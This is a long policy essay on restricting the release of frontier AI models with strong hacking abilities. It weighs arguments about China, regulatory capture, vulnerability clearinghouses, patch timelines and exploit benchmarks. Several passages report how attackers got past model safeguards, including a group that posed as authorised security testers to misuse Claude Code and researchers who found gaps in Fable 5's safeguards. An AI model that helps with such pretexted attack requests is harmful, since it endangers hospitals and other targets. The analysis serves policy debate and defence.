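Some people oppose letting an auditor, a judge or an intelligence agency hold up a model's release. They would let American companies release what they like, and focus on fixing software and prosecuting people who attack it. Their best-known spokesman is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who stepped down as President Trump's AI "czar" in March 2026 but continued to advise him. Few of them want models without safeguards. Sacks thinks safety is the developers' job and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Under this approach, Model K's developer would still decide how to protect its model, but nobody in government could stop the launch.

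### The race with China

Trump made the first argument when he called off the signing of his AI order on 21 May, saying he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Sacks estimated that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

On that estimate, the 90-day review in the draft order could have used up between a third and a half of the lead before any customer saw the model. A 30-day review could use up between a ninth and a sixth. Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could fit the review in with their other preparations for launch, and he stressed that these were calendar days (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes his post). So he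 can accept a review that doesn't delay the launch.

But delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily delay development of the next one. While the NSA tests Model K, its developer can keep training Model L. If every model waits 30 days, customers get each one 30 days late. Those delays add up from one model to the next only if the developer needs Model K's revenue or its users' feedback to build Model L, which is probably true to some extent.

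In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus agrees that China is catching up but denies that too much regulation is the reason. The timing supports him, because Trump dropped President Biden's rule on sharing safety tests within hours of taking office in January 2025.

Sacks's forecast that Chinese models would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months is a better argument. If he is right, the "real issue is not what the American labs do", as he told Fox Business (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*), and only repairs will help in the long run. But six months is also roughly the head start that a restricted release is supposed to give defenders, so his forecast doesn't settle whether to restrict releases.

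### Who gains from a warning

The second argument is that developers may have a commercial motive for warning about their own models. Calling a model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. If the warning leads to a law, a rich company can pay for the assessors and lawyers and withstand the delay, but a new competitor may not be able to. When companies shape the rules of their own industry to suit themselves, it is called regulatory capture.

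In September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the leaders' concerns as overblown or self-serving. David Sacks replied that a company that wants to slow down doesn't need Washington's permission, and he pointed to product liability, the rule that manufacturers pay for harm their products cause (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

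A company that slows down alone loses business to its competitors, so it can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody. It can also want the rule in order to hurt smaller rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger. Product liability would also be hard to use, because a hospital suing over an attack would have to find out which model the attacker had used and show that the model's help made a difference.

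The events of June don't look much like capture. Anthropic had warned the public about Mythos-class models, yet the government forced the company's two best models off the market over a reported jailbreak, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Some of the evidence of danger also comes from people who don't sell models. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The capture argument is a good reason to keep developers from writing the thresholds, but a much weaker reason to have none.

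Other opponents worry that politicians would use release controls to influence what models say. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, describes how China made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's answers fitted "core socialist values". He expects an American check on models' hacking ability to expand in the same way, until a later administration asks why a model disagrees with federal policy. Sacks similarly predicted in November that officials would use model approvals to suppress "disinformation" and dissent, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

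The risk is real, but Congress could reduce it by limiting reviews to a model's hacking ability and letting companies challenge decisions in court. The executive branch has also shown that it can pressure a developer even without an approval system. Sacks argues against official discretion, yet he defended the controls on Anthropic the day after the government imposed them. Loesel is more consistent, and would keep the voluntary testing at CAISI.

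### Defenders need the same abilities

The third argument is that controls mostly hurt people who obey them. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that no law can separate attack from defence if the technology doesn't. In an earlier case, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on "intrusion software" in 2013. The definition was so vague that it also covered legitimate break-in testing, and after protests the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule for applying the controls.

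Cody also cites an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and the model did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. Cody concludes that no export rule could have prevented this. But if a tester's request looks the same as a spy's, the sensible response is to check who is asking, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for their less restricted models.

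CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that security workers who use GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 say the safeguards hinder defensive work but don't meaningfully prevent it. Eran Kinsbruner of the security firm Checkmarx was the most frustrated. He could scan files on his own machine but not code in online repositories such as GitHub, which he said "makes not too much sense" for a company whose customers keep their code in thousands of them. He also complained that a scan of one medium-sized project nearly used up his allowance in 26 minutes and produced only a list of possible threats. Checkmarx sells software for finding flaws, so he isn't a neutral reviewer of a competing tool.

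Cato Networks, which has trusted access from OpenAI, had a better experience. It uses the models to scan its own code before each release and to prioritize fixes. These are only a few companies, and a security firm with a contact at OpenAI is better placed than a volunteer who maintains free software. Still, this evidence suggests that defenders lose some time and money to the safeguards, and much more when they lose a model altogether, as Mythos 5's users did in June.

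Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that controls on American models might delay adversaries by a few months, but that he wasn't sure this "small hiccup" justified the effect on law-abiding defenders.

### Publishing flaws for everyone to see

Security researchers had a similar argument long before AI. In the 1990s many software makers ignored private reports of flaws, or threatened the people who sent them. Some researchers responded by publishing the full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Users could then protect themselves, and the embarrassed software maker had to produce a fix. Bruce Schneier was still defending the practice in 2007, arguing that companies treat a secret flaw as a public relations problem and that criminals may already know about it.

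Most researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure, in which the maker gets time to write a fix before the details come out. AI has strengthened the case for waiting, because AI tools have cut the time from published details to a working exploit to hours. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that news of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early in October. A researcher published a reconstruction before there was a patch, and attempted attacks began before most administrators knew they had anything to fix.

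Releasing a new model only to a list of trusted partners can harm everyone left off the list, as early notice of the Heartbleed flaw did in 2014. A few companies were told about the flaw early and then advertised that they were safe, while the makers of Linux systems were caught unprepared.

The old argument for publishing software flaws applies only partly to releasing models. Publishing one flaw puts pressure on one company, which can fix it, while releasing Model K gives everyone a way to find flaws in thousands of products before most of their makers know about them. Public pressure also works best on a company that could fix its software but won't, and does little to help two volunteers who already have 300 reports to read.

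### Gold Eagle

The main alternative that opponents of release controls can offer is faster repair of software flaws, and Trump's order of 2 June includes a programme for it. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and any companies willing to join. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. A senior official said it was meant to stop people from duplicating work on the same flaws, and that government and industry engineers would then decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House declined to name the companies taking part.

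If three companies each use a different model to scan the same email server and all report the same flaw, the maintainers would normally have to read all three reports. Under Gold Eagle, the reports go into VINCE, an existing system run by Carnegie Mellon University. Software there merges the duplicates, ranks the remaining reports and passes them to the university's coordination centre, whose analysts can contact the maintainers and later help distribute the patch.

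A month after the launch, experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) saw some value in this but doubted it would work at the necessary scale. Katie Moussouris said the centre could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for months. She also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws is a "juicy target". Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well, and that Congress had given the government's share of it to CISA, not the Treasury. Three private schemes, Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, had started within weeks of Gold Eagle. Dan Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, was more positive and thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

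A bigger weakness is that nobody has to fix anything. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed as an open question what commitments, if any, software makers and the owners of critical systems would make to write or install patches. A former government security chief told GovCIO Media & Research that companies also hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet, because they don't know what legal protection they would have (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, lawyers were still telling clients in early September to consider liability and confidentiality before joining.

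The day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk. Warner also called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent said the only difference was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

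Moussouris, one of the best-informed critics of the June controls, wants more regulation of software rather than of models. She thinks finding flaws was never the real difficulty. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that owners had patched only 97 (about 6%) of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported. Her remedies include legal liability for commercial software makers and public money for the people who maintain free software. She also suggests making companies spend part of their profits on the free code they use.

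### Tools for hospitals, charges for hackers

Section 2 also gave CISA 30 days to help small hospitals, banks and utilities get better security tools. Budget officials had to look for grant money for using AI to find flaws, and the personnel office had to recruit more security specialists. The American Bankers Association welcomed the clearinghouse but said success depended on banks of every size getting information and tools they could use, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026).

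Trump's order provides no new money. Kertai and Castro had proposed that Congress create a one-time $500 million fund to match what others spend on using frontier models to find and fix flaws. CISA is also in a weak position to lead the work. It has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, as CyberScoop reported in November, and Stamos says the administration hollowed it out.

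In Section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes once inside. Prosecutors would use existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This approach punishes the attacker without restricting the tool, as the law does with most tools. It works best on criminals within reach of American police. In 2020 the Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya, but they were in Russia. Even a successful prosecution comes after the harm is done, such as a hospital losing its records.

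CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, which Google's charitable arm paid for, contains a much fuller programme. Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams want organisations to spend the next few months finding and patching flaws with frontier models, then set up AI systems that watch for attacks around the clock. They would have the government:

- set minimum security requirements for all software it buys, which would take effect six months after officials agree on them
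- pay for repairs to free software and to the old control systems in water and power plants
- track successful break-ins through CISA and a new research centre, which could publish trends every quarter.

Kuntz and Williams also want Congress to require companies to find and patch flaws, or at least to reward those that do. They concede that the best results from AI defences so far come from trials and controlled settings, and that there will be a period of severe vulnerability before such systems are widespread.

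Kuntz and Williams don't regard any of this as a substitute for checking models. They want the government to require a 30-day review before release, and the NSA to disclose any flaw it finds during one. People who oppose release controls can use the rest of the programme in their argument, but Kuntz and Williams support such controls.

### Model K without a release control

Suppose Model K goes on sale on 1 April with no review and no early access for defenders. That morning the developer tells the email server's maintainers about all two dozen flaws, and they publish fixes a week later. A large bank installs them overnight. A rural hospital with one IT worker takes three months. Such delays are common. Among IT service providers surveyed by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week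 in review* (2026). Until the hospital installs the fixes, anyone who can get Model K to write an exploit can attack the hospital.

Sacks would answer that the hospital was never safe, since the flaws were there before Model K, and that a Chinese model would soon find them too. Attackers also use few of the flaws that are found. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 by October 2026, including over 1,400 that month, but CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of those under known attack, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 23 October. If that ratio lasts, an overworked administrator can fix the flaws under attack first. It may not last if a cheap model can write exploits for the rest.

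The hacking tool ARTEX offers some evidence for each side. A Chinese engineer released it in July, and the FBI warned in November that it lets people with little skill attack many targets at once, sometimes gaining high-level access in under three hours. The engineer withdrew it in October, but it kept spreading, according to Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026). Investigators suspect that hackers used it to enter an unclassified CIA system, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*. An American approval rule would not have bound the engineer, as Sacks would point out. But ARTEX shows that a developer can't take back a tool once others have copies, and that the US government had not secured its own systems in time.

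The main practical problem with relying on repair is that Washington can allow a model's release in a day, but it can't get thousands of hospitals and water companies to update their systems that quickly, and Gold Eagle doesn't require them to try. The argument for unrestricted releases would be much stronger if its supporters in government had first paid for the repairs or made software companies liable for leaving known flaws unfixed.

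## Does holding a model back give defenders enough time?

Holding a model back makes sense only if defenders can use the time. They have to find the flaws the model could exploit, write fixes and get them installed before somebody else has a model that can exploit them too. A six-month delay is long enough for a flaw that takes two months to repair everywhere, but not for one that takes three years.

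A shorter race also takes place during the patch gap, as owners install a published fix and attackers build an exploit from it. Holding back a strong model helps here too, because fewer people can build the exploit quickly.

### How far Mythos Preview was ahead

If older models could already do what Mythos Preview did, holding it back would have achieved nothing. The best-known evidence that they couldn't comes from tests on Firefox. Early in 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the browser's code for two weeks, and it found 22 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws. It made several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, and two worked.

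In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) concluded on 6 March that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but they doubted this would last very long. The advantage lasted about a month. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times and got partway on 29 more attempts.

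The 181 are successful attempts, so several may use the same flaw. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and the test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Firefox's other defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's two exploits. The experiment shows a large change in skill, but not that Mythos Preview could have attacked 181 Firefox users. In a separate case, though, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a browser and escaped its sandbox.

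Two harder tests, both built mainly by university researchers, came out in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and leaves V8's sandbox on. A program scores the runs, and the test's designers checked the records of the runs Anthropic did itself. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, V8 and Linux, and a two-hour limit for each.

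Xiao and colleagues studied the shorter period, from the publication of a fix to an exploit. They gave models with no internet access recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows, and had them work backwards from the fixes to an attack.

| Test | Mythos Preview succeeded on | Comparison | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | 181 attempts | Opus 4.6: 2 | No sandbox |
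| ExploitBench | 21 of 41 flaws | Other models in the same set-up: 0 | The model received the fix |
| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 | Some protections off, and the model received a description of the flaw |
| Firefox fixes | 8 of 18 | Opus 4.8: 2 | JavaScript engine only, without the rest of the browser |
| Windows fixes | 8 of 21 | Opus 4.8: 0 | The attacker already had an account on the machine |

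Anthropic ran its own models in all five tests, and it had a commercial reason to show off Mythos Preview and a political reason to show that restricting it was wise. Still, the five tests had different designs and supported the same conclusion, and outsiders built two of them. ExploitBench stopped being useful for comparing the best models after about three months, once Astra had scored 100%.

Bruce Schneier is unconvinced, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The results in the table don't refute him, because they measure how well models exploit flaws. Anthropic itself says that older models find serious flaws almost everywhere they look. But if older models can find flaws and only the newest can reliably exploit them, a restricted release still keeps the more dangerous skill from attackers, and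 defenders without access can start looking for flaws with older models.

### The simulated network attack

An exploit is only one part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more of the process with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that starts from a foothold inside a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

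Nobody was defending the network, and it lacked common security tools. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once inside their networks, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Many hospitals and local utilities are poorly defended.

By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial site, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 in 10 in an earlier result.

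Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A model with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten, so the differences between one, three and six successes may be partly luck. The results are better evidence that several models can now carry out the whole attack, which none could at the start of the year.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long, and the faster rate about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview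 completed all six every time.

### How soon other developers caught up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 30 April, AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to any customer. The two models performed about equally well on the simulated network. So if restricting Mythos Preview was meant to keep this level of ability off the open market, it worked for about three weeks.

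That is a little unfair to Anthropic, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards. A criminal who wanted its help with an attack had to get past them without OpenAI noticing and closing the account. Fable 5 and Astra, which were on sale by early September, also had safeguards. The head start against people who can't get past these safeguards therefore lasts longer than 23 days, until somebody publishes the weights of an equally strong model.

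In July, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on AISI's short tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder noted.

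The gap may have shortened, leaving defenders less time, simply because the whole field is speeding up, even if open-weight developers are no closer in ability. Suppose their models can always handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can. Their lag is then the time it takes for task length to double, so when that time falls from eight months to 4.7 months, the lag does too. Those two figures fall within AISI's old and new ranges for the gap, respectively. This is a rough calculation, and the measurements come from different sets of tests.

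An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026 if it came four to seven months after 7 April. That estimate could easily be too early, because GLM-5.2 had caught up with Opus 4.6, which managed two Firefox exploits, and the hard part was the jump from two to Mythos Preview's 181. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model that its developer planned to publish with open weights, and found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks.

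In May, Cheng and colleagues had already made the same forecast as Anthropic, 6 to 12 months, which would put widely available models of this strength between late November 2026 and late May 2027. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, seemed to have a similar period in mind in their open letter of 27 August. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and named hospitals and water treatment plants as targets, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful name for these months, the "defenders' window". Many signatories sell security products or AI models, so they gain from urgency, but the forecast is still reasonable given how fast GPT-5.5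 arrived.

Meserole, speaking for the developers' industry body, told Congress that there had been no sudden jump in capability. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. But a test with a maximum score of 100% can't show a large jump near the top, and writing software isn't the same as attacking it. On AISI's cyber tasks there was a jump, and two companies made it within weeks of each other. Whether or not capability jumped, one company's lead over the others is short.

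A developer can hold its model back longer, but it cannot control when a competitor releases an equally strong one. Once such a model is available without safeguards, keeping the original restricted mainly inconveniences defenders.

### What Glasswing found, and what people fixed

Anthropic's first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update of 22 May, doesn't give a total for the flaws the partners had found and fixed by then.

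Mozilla's results are clearer. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 from the search with Opus 4.6. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that in 2025 a single such flaw would have been a "red-alert", and that so many at once made his team wonder whether they could keep up (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*). Mozilla, which has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates to all Firefox users, did keep up.

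The increase from 22 to 271 also shows that a thorough search with one model doesn't find every flaw in the browser. The next model found twelve times as many, although the two searches may have differed in scope and effort. Defenders may need a new head start with each generation of models, at least until models begin to run out of flaws to find. Anthropic gives no date, but it expects that to happen eventually and defenders to end up ahead, as they did after researchers developed tools that bombard programs with random input.

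Progress has been much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found there. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
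| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. Anthropic reported 3,225 flaws without waiting for an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked it to. The 6,009 confirmed flaws overstate the number of useful finds. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that they include duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

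In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, examined an earlier version of these records. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 fixed flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and found one real security flaw among them.

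These are good reasons to distrust the headline totals, but they don't change the main finding much. Even if half of the "serious" flaws are less serious than Claude rated them, thousands still await repair. Garrity agrees that such models are very useful for finding flaws.

The pace of repair is more worrying. Between the late-August update that Garrity examined and 2 November, the number of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need roughly four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws that Anthropic has reported, without counting any new ones. The real backlog is probably smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports don't deserve a fix. Maintainers may also be fixing the most dangerous flaws first. The public records include flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and nginx, which much of the internet runs on, so a few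 hundred fixes can protect many people.

Even so, at three fixes a day, holding a model back for another month would bring about 90 more repairs to open-source software. Adding maintainers would achieve more than a longer delay. Some maintainers told Anthropic in May to slow down its reports because they needed time to write fixes. Companies that repair their own code are far quicker. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day.

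Anthropic's slow reporting creates its own risk, because attackers could find the same flaws while its reports wait for review. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. VulnCheck had earlier pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The OpenSSL case shows that others can find the same flaws without Mythos Preview.

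### A browser and a hospital pump

Firefox is among the fastest software to patch, and a hospital's infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, is among the slowest. Firefox downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart to install them. A pump may run for years on software that only its manufacturer can change, and staff can't restart it while it is treating a patient.

Suppose a defender starts searching both with Mythos Preview on 7 April, and that the pump uses a common open-source library for its network connection. The times for finding and fixing a flaw come from Anthropic's published experience, as do the 19 days Mozilla typically took to get a public fix into a Firefox release. The other figures are assumptions, though three months to install a critical fix is common in the survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

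| Step | Firefox | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 14 days | 14 days |
| Write the fix | 14 days | 14 days, for the library |
| Release the update | 19 days | 90 days (assumed), for the manufacturer to build and test it |
| Install it | 7 days (assumed) | 90 to 180 days (assumed), until the next maintenance |
| **Total** | **54 days** | **208 to 298 days** |
| **Date of repair** | **31 May 2026** | **1 November 2026 to 30 January 2027** |

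The restriction gave Mozilla enough time, or nearly enough, to make Firefox safe from this flaw. Firefox was safe by the end of May, a month after AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, but nine days before Fable 5 went on sale and at least two months before the earliest likely date for an equally strong open-weight model.

The pump might not get its update in time, even with the shorter wait for maintenance. That wait puts the update on 1 November, just before the end of the period in which an open-weight equivalent would appear, based on AISI's measured lag. With the longer wait, the update comes almost three months after that period ends, which is soon enough only if Anthropic's slower forecast is right. Both cases assume that the manufacturer still supports the pump. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, no delay is long enough, and the hospital has to replace the pump or cut it off from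 the rest of the network.

These totals also depend on the defender looking at the right code in the first two weeks and on nobody waiting in a queue. Neither is true for most open-source software.

Defenders have less time once a fix becomes public, because attackers can use it to build an exploit before users install it. A Firefox fix is visible in Mozilla's public code an estimated 26 days before a typical user has installed it. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built its first exploit from a Firefox fix in just under an hour, and all eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should shorten the 26 days considerably, but no browser maker can get everyone to restart within an hour.

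For the pump, the library's fix becomes public on day 28 and reaches the hospital on day 208 at the earliest. Anyone can read a description of the pump's weakness in the library's code for at least six months. Maintainers sometimes warn device makers privately before publishing a fix, but a popular library may be in thousands of products whose makers they have never heard of.

Attackers used to need weeks as well. The WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 study, the security firm Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of turning a Windows fix into a full exploit with Mythos Preview at about $2,000. They calculate that the model would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before Microsoft's managed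 update service had delivered the fixes to any machine.

An exploit still has to reach its target undetected, so $2,000 doesn't buy a successful attack. But few people had the skill to write exploits, which used to protect anyone who was slow to patch. Restricting the strongest models preserves some of that protection for a while. This may be the best argument for a restricted release, since it protects even people who have never heard of Glasswing. They lose that protection all at once when a similar model becomes freely available.

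### Weak cryptography, where the change takes years

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a problem that takes much longer to fix. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they wrote that tests of unreleased models had led each company's researchers, independently, to mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that people rely on online. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

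The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. These methods use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for them. Switching also avoids one problem with repairing software, which is that a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, as FreeBSD's did. A bank that switches to a published standard reveals nothing about how to break the old one.

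Secrecy can therefore do more good here than for a browser flaw, but it has to last much longer. The two companies had planned to switch their systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is keeping its timetable, under which the most important services switch by the start of 2031 and everyone else by 2035. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, but thought the timetable was sufficient (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

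On the NCSC's timetable, the secret has to be kept for about four years to protect important services and up to nine to protect the rest. Two companies have just made such discoveries independently within the same few months. They may have found different weaknesses, so this doesn't prove that either is easy to rediscover. But the companies warn in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. Announcing that a weakness exists, even without details, also encourages others to look for it.

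Unlike outsiders, Whitehouse knows what the discovery is. If exploiting it would take enormous computing power, 2031 may be safe. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies say the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". But Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote after a private briefing that it was "a big deal" and that nobody should underestimate it (Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Nobody without a briefing can tell how much of the urgency comes from the discovery and how much from the older worry about quantum computers.

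Some data may already be impossible to protect, because attackers can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it. The NSA says that adversaries are doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the change comes too late for some of the data.

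Suppose a hospital must keep patients' records private for ten years and replaces its old encryption at the start of 2031, about four years from now. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until 2041, so the hospital is safe only if no attacker can break the old encryption for 14 years. If it switched by mid-2027, as the two companies plan to, the old encryption would need to hold for about ten and a half years. Switching earlier helps, but most of the requirement comes from how long the records stay sensitive, which the hospital can't change.

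In its 2 December advisory, the NSA told agencies that run national security systems to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Isolating and monitoring is also about the best a hospital can do for a pump that no longer gets updates. The hospital can start today, whatever developers decide about their models, but these measures don't protect records that somebody has already copied.

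## Can anyone test these models reliably and safely?

Any control over the release of these models depends on tests. A company needs them to apply its own threshold, the NSA needs them to decide which models are covered, and an auditor or a judge would rely largely on test results. But a test may miss a dangerous ability, and in July 2026 several tests led to attacks on real organisations.

### Why a test can't prove a model safe

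An ability test measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the finished product. Model K, the invented model, already showed its ability by writing five exploits for an email server. A safeguard test would check whether a stranger could get those exploits from the version on sale. If the developer published Model K's weights, only the ability test would matter, because anyone could remove the safeguards.

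When a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do (2024)* calls this a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Safeguard tests have the same weakness. Before the launch of Fable 5, testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers then found a narrower gap in its safeguards within three days.

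Suppose Model K has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a certain hospital's network on each independent attempt. Testers who try 100 times have a 90% chance of never seeing it succeed. Criminals who try 3,000 times have a 95% chance of at least one success. The hospital might notice attempts on its live network before one succeeds, but the criminals can practise on their own copy of its software as often as they like.

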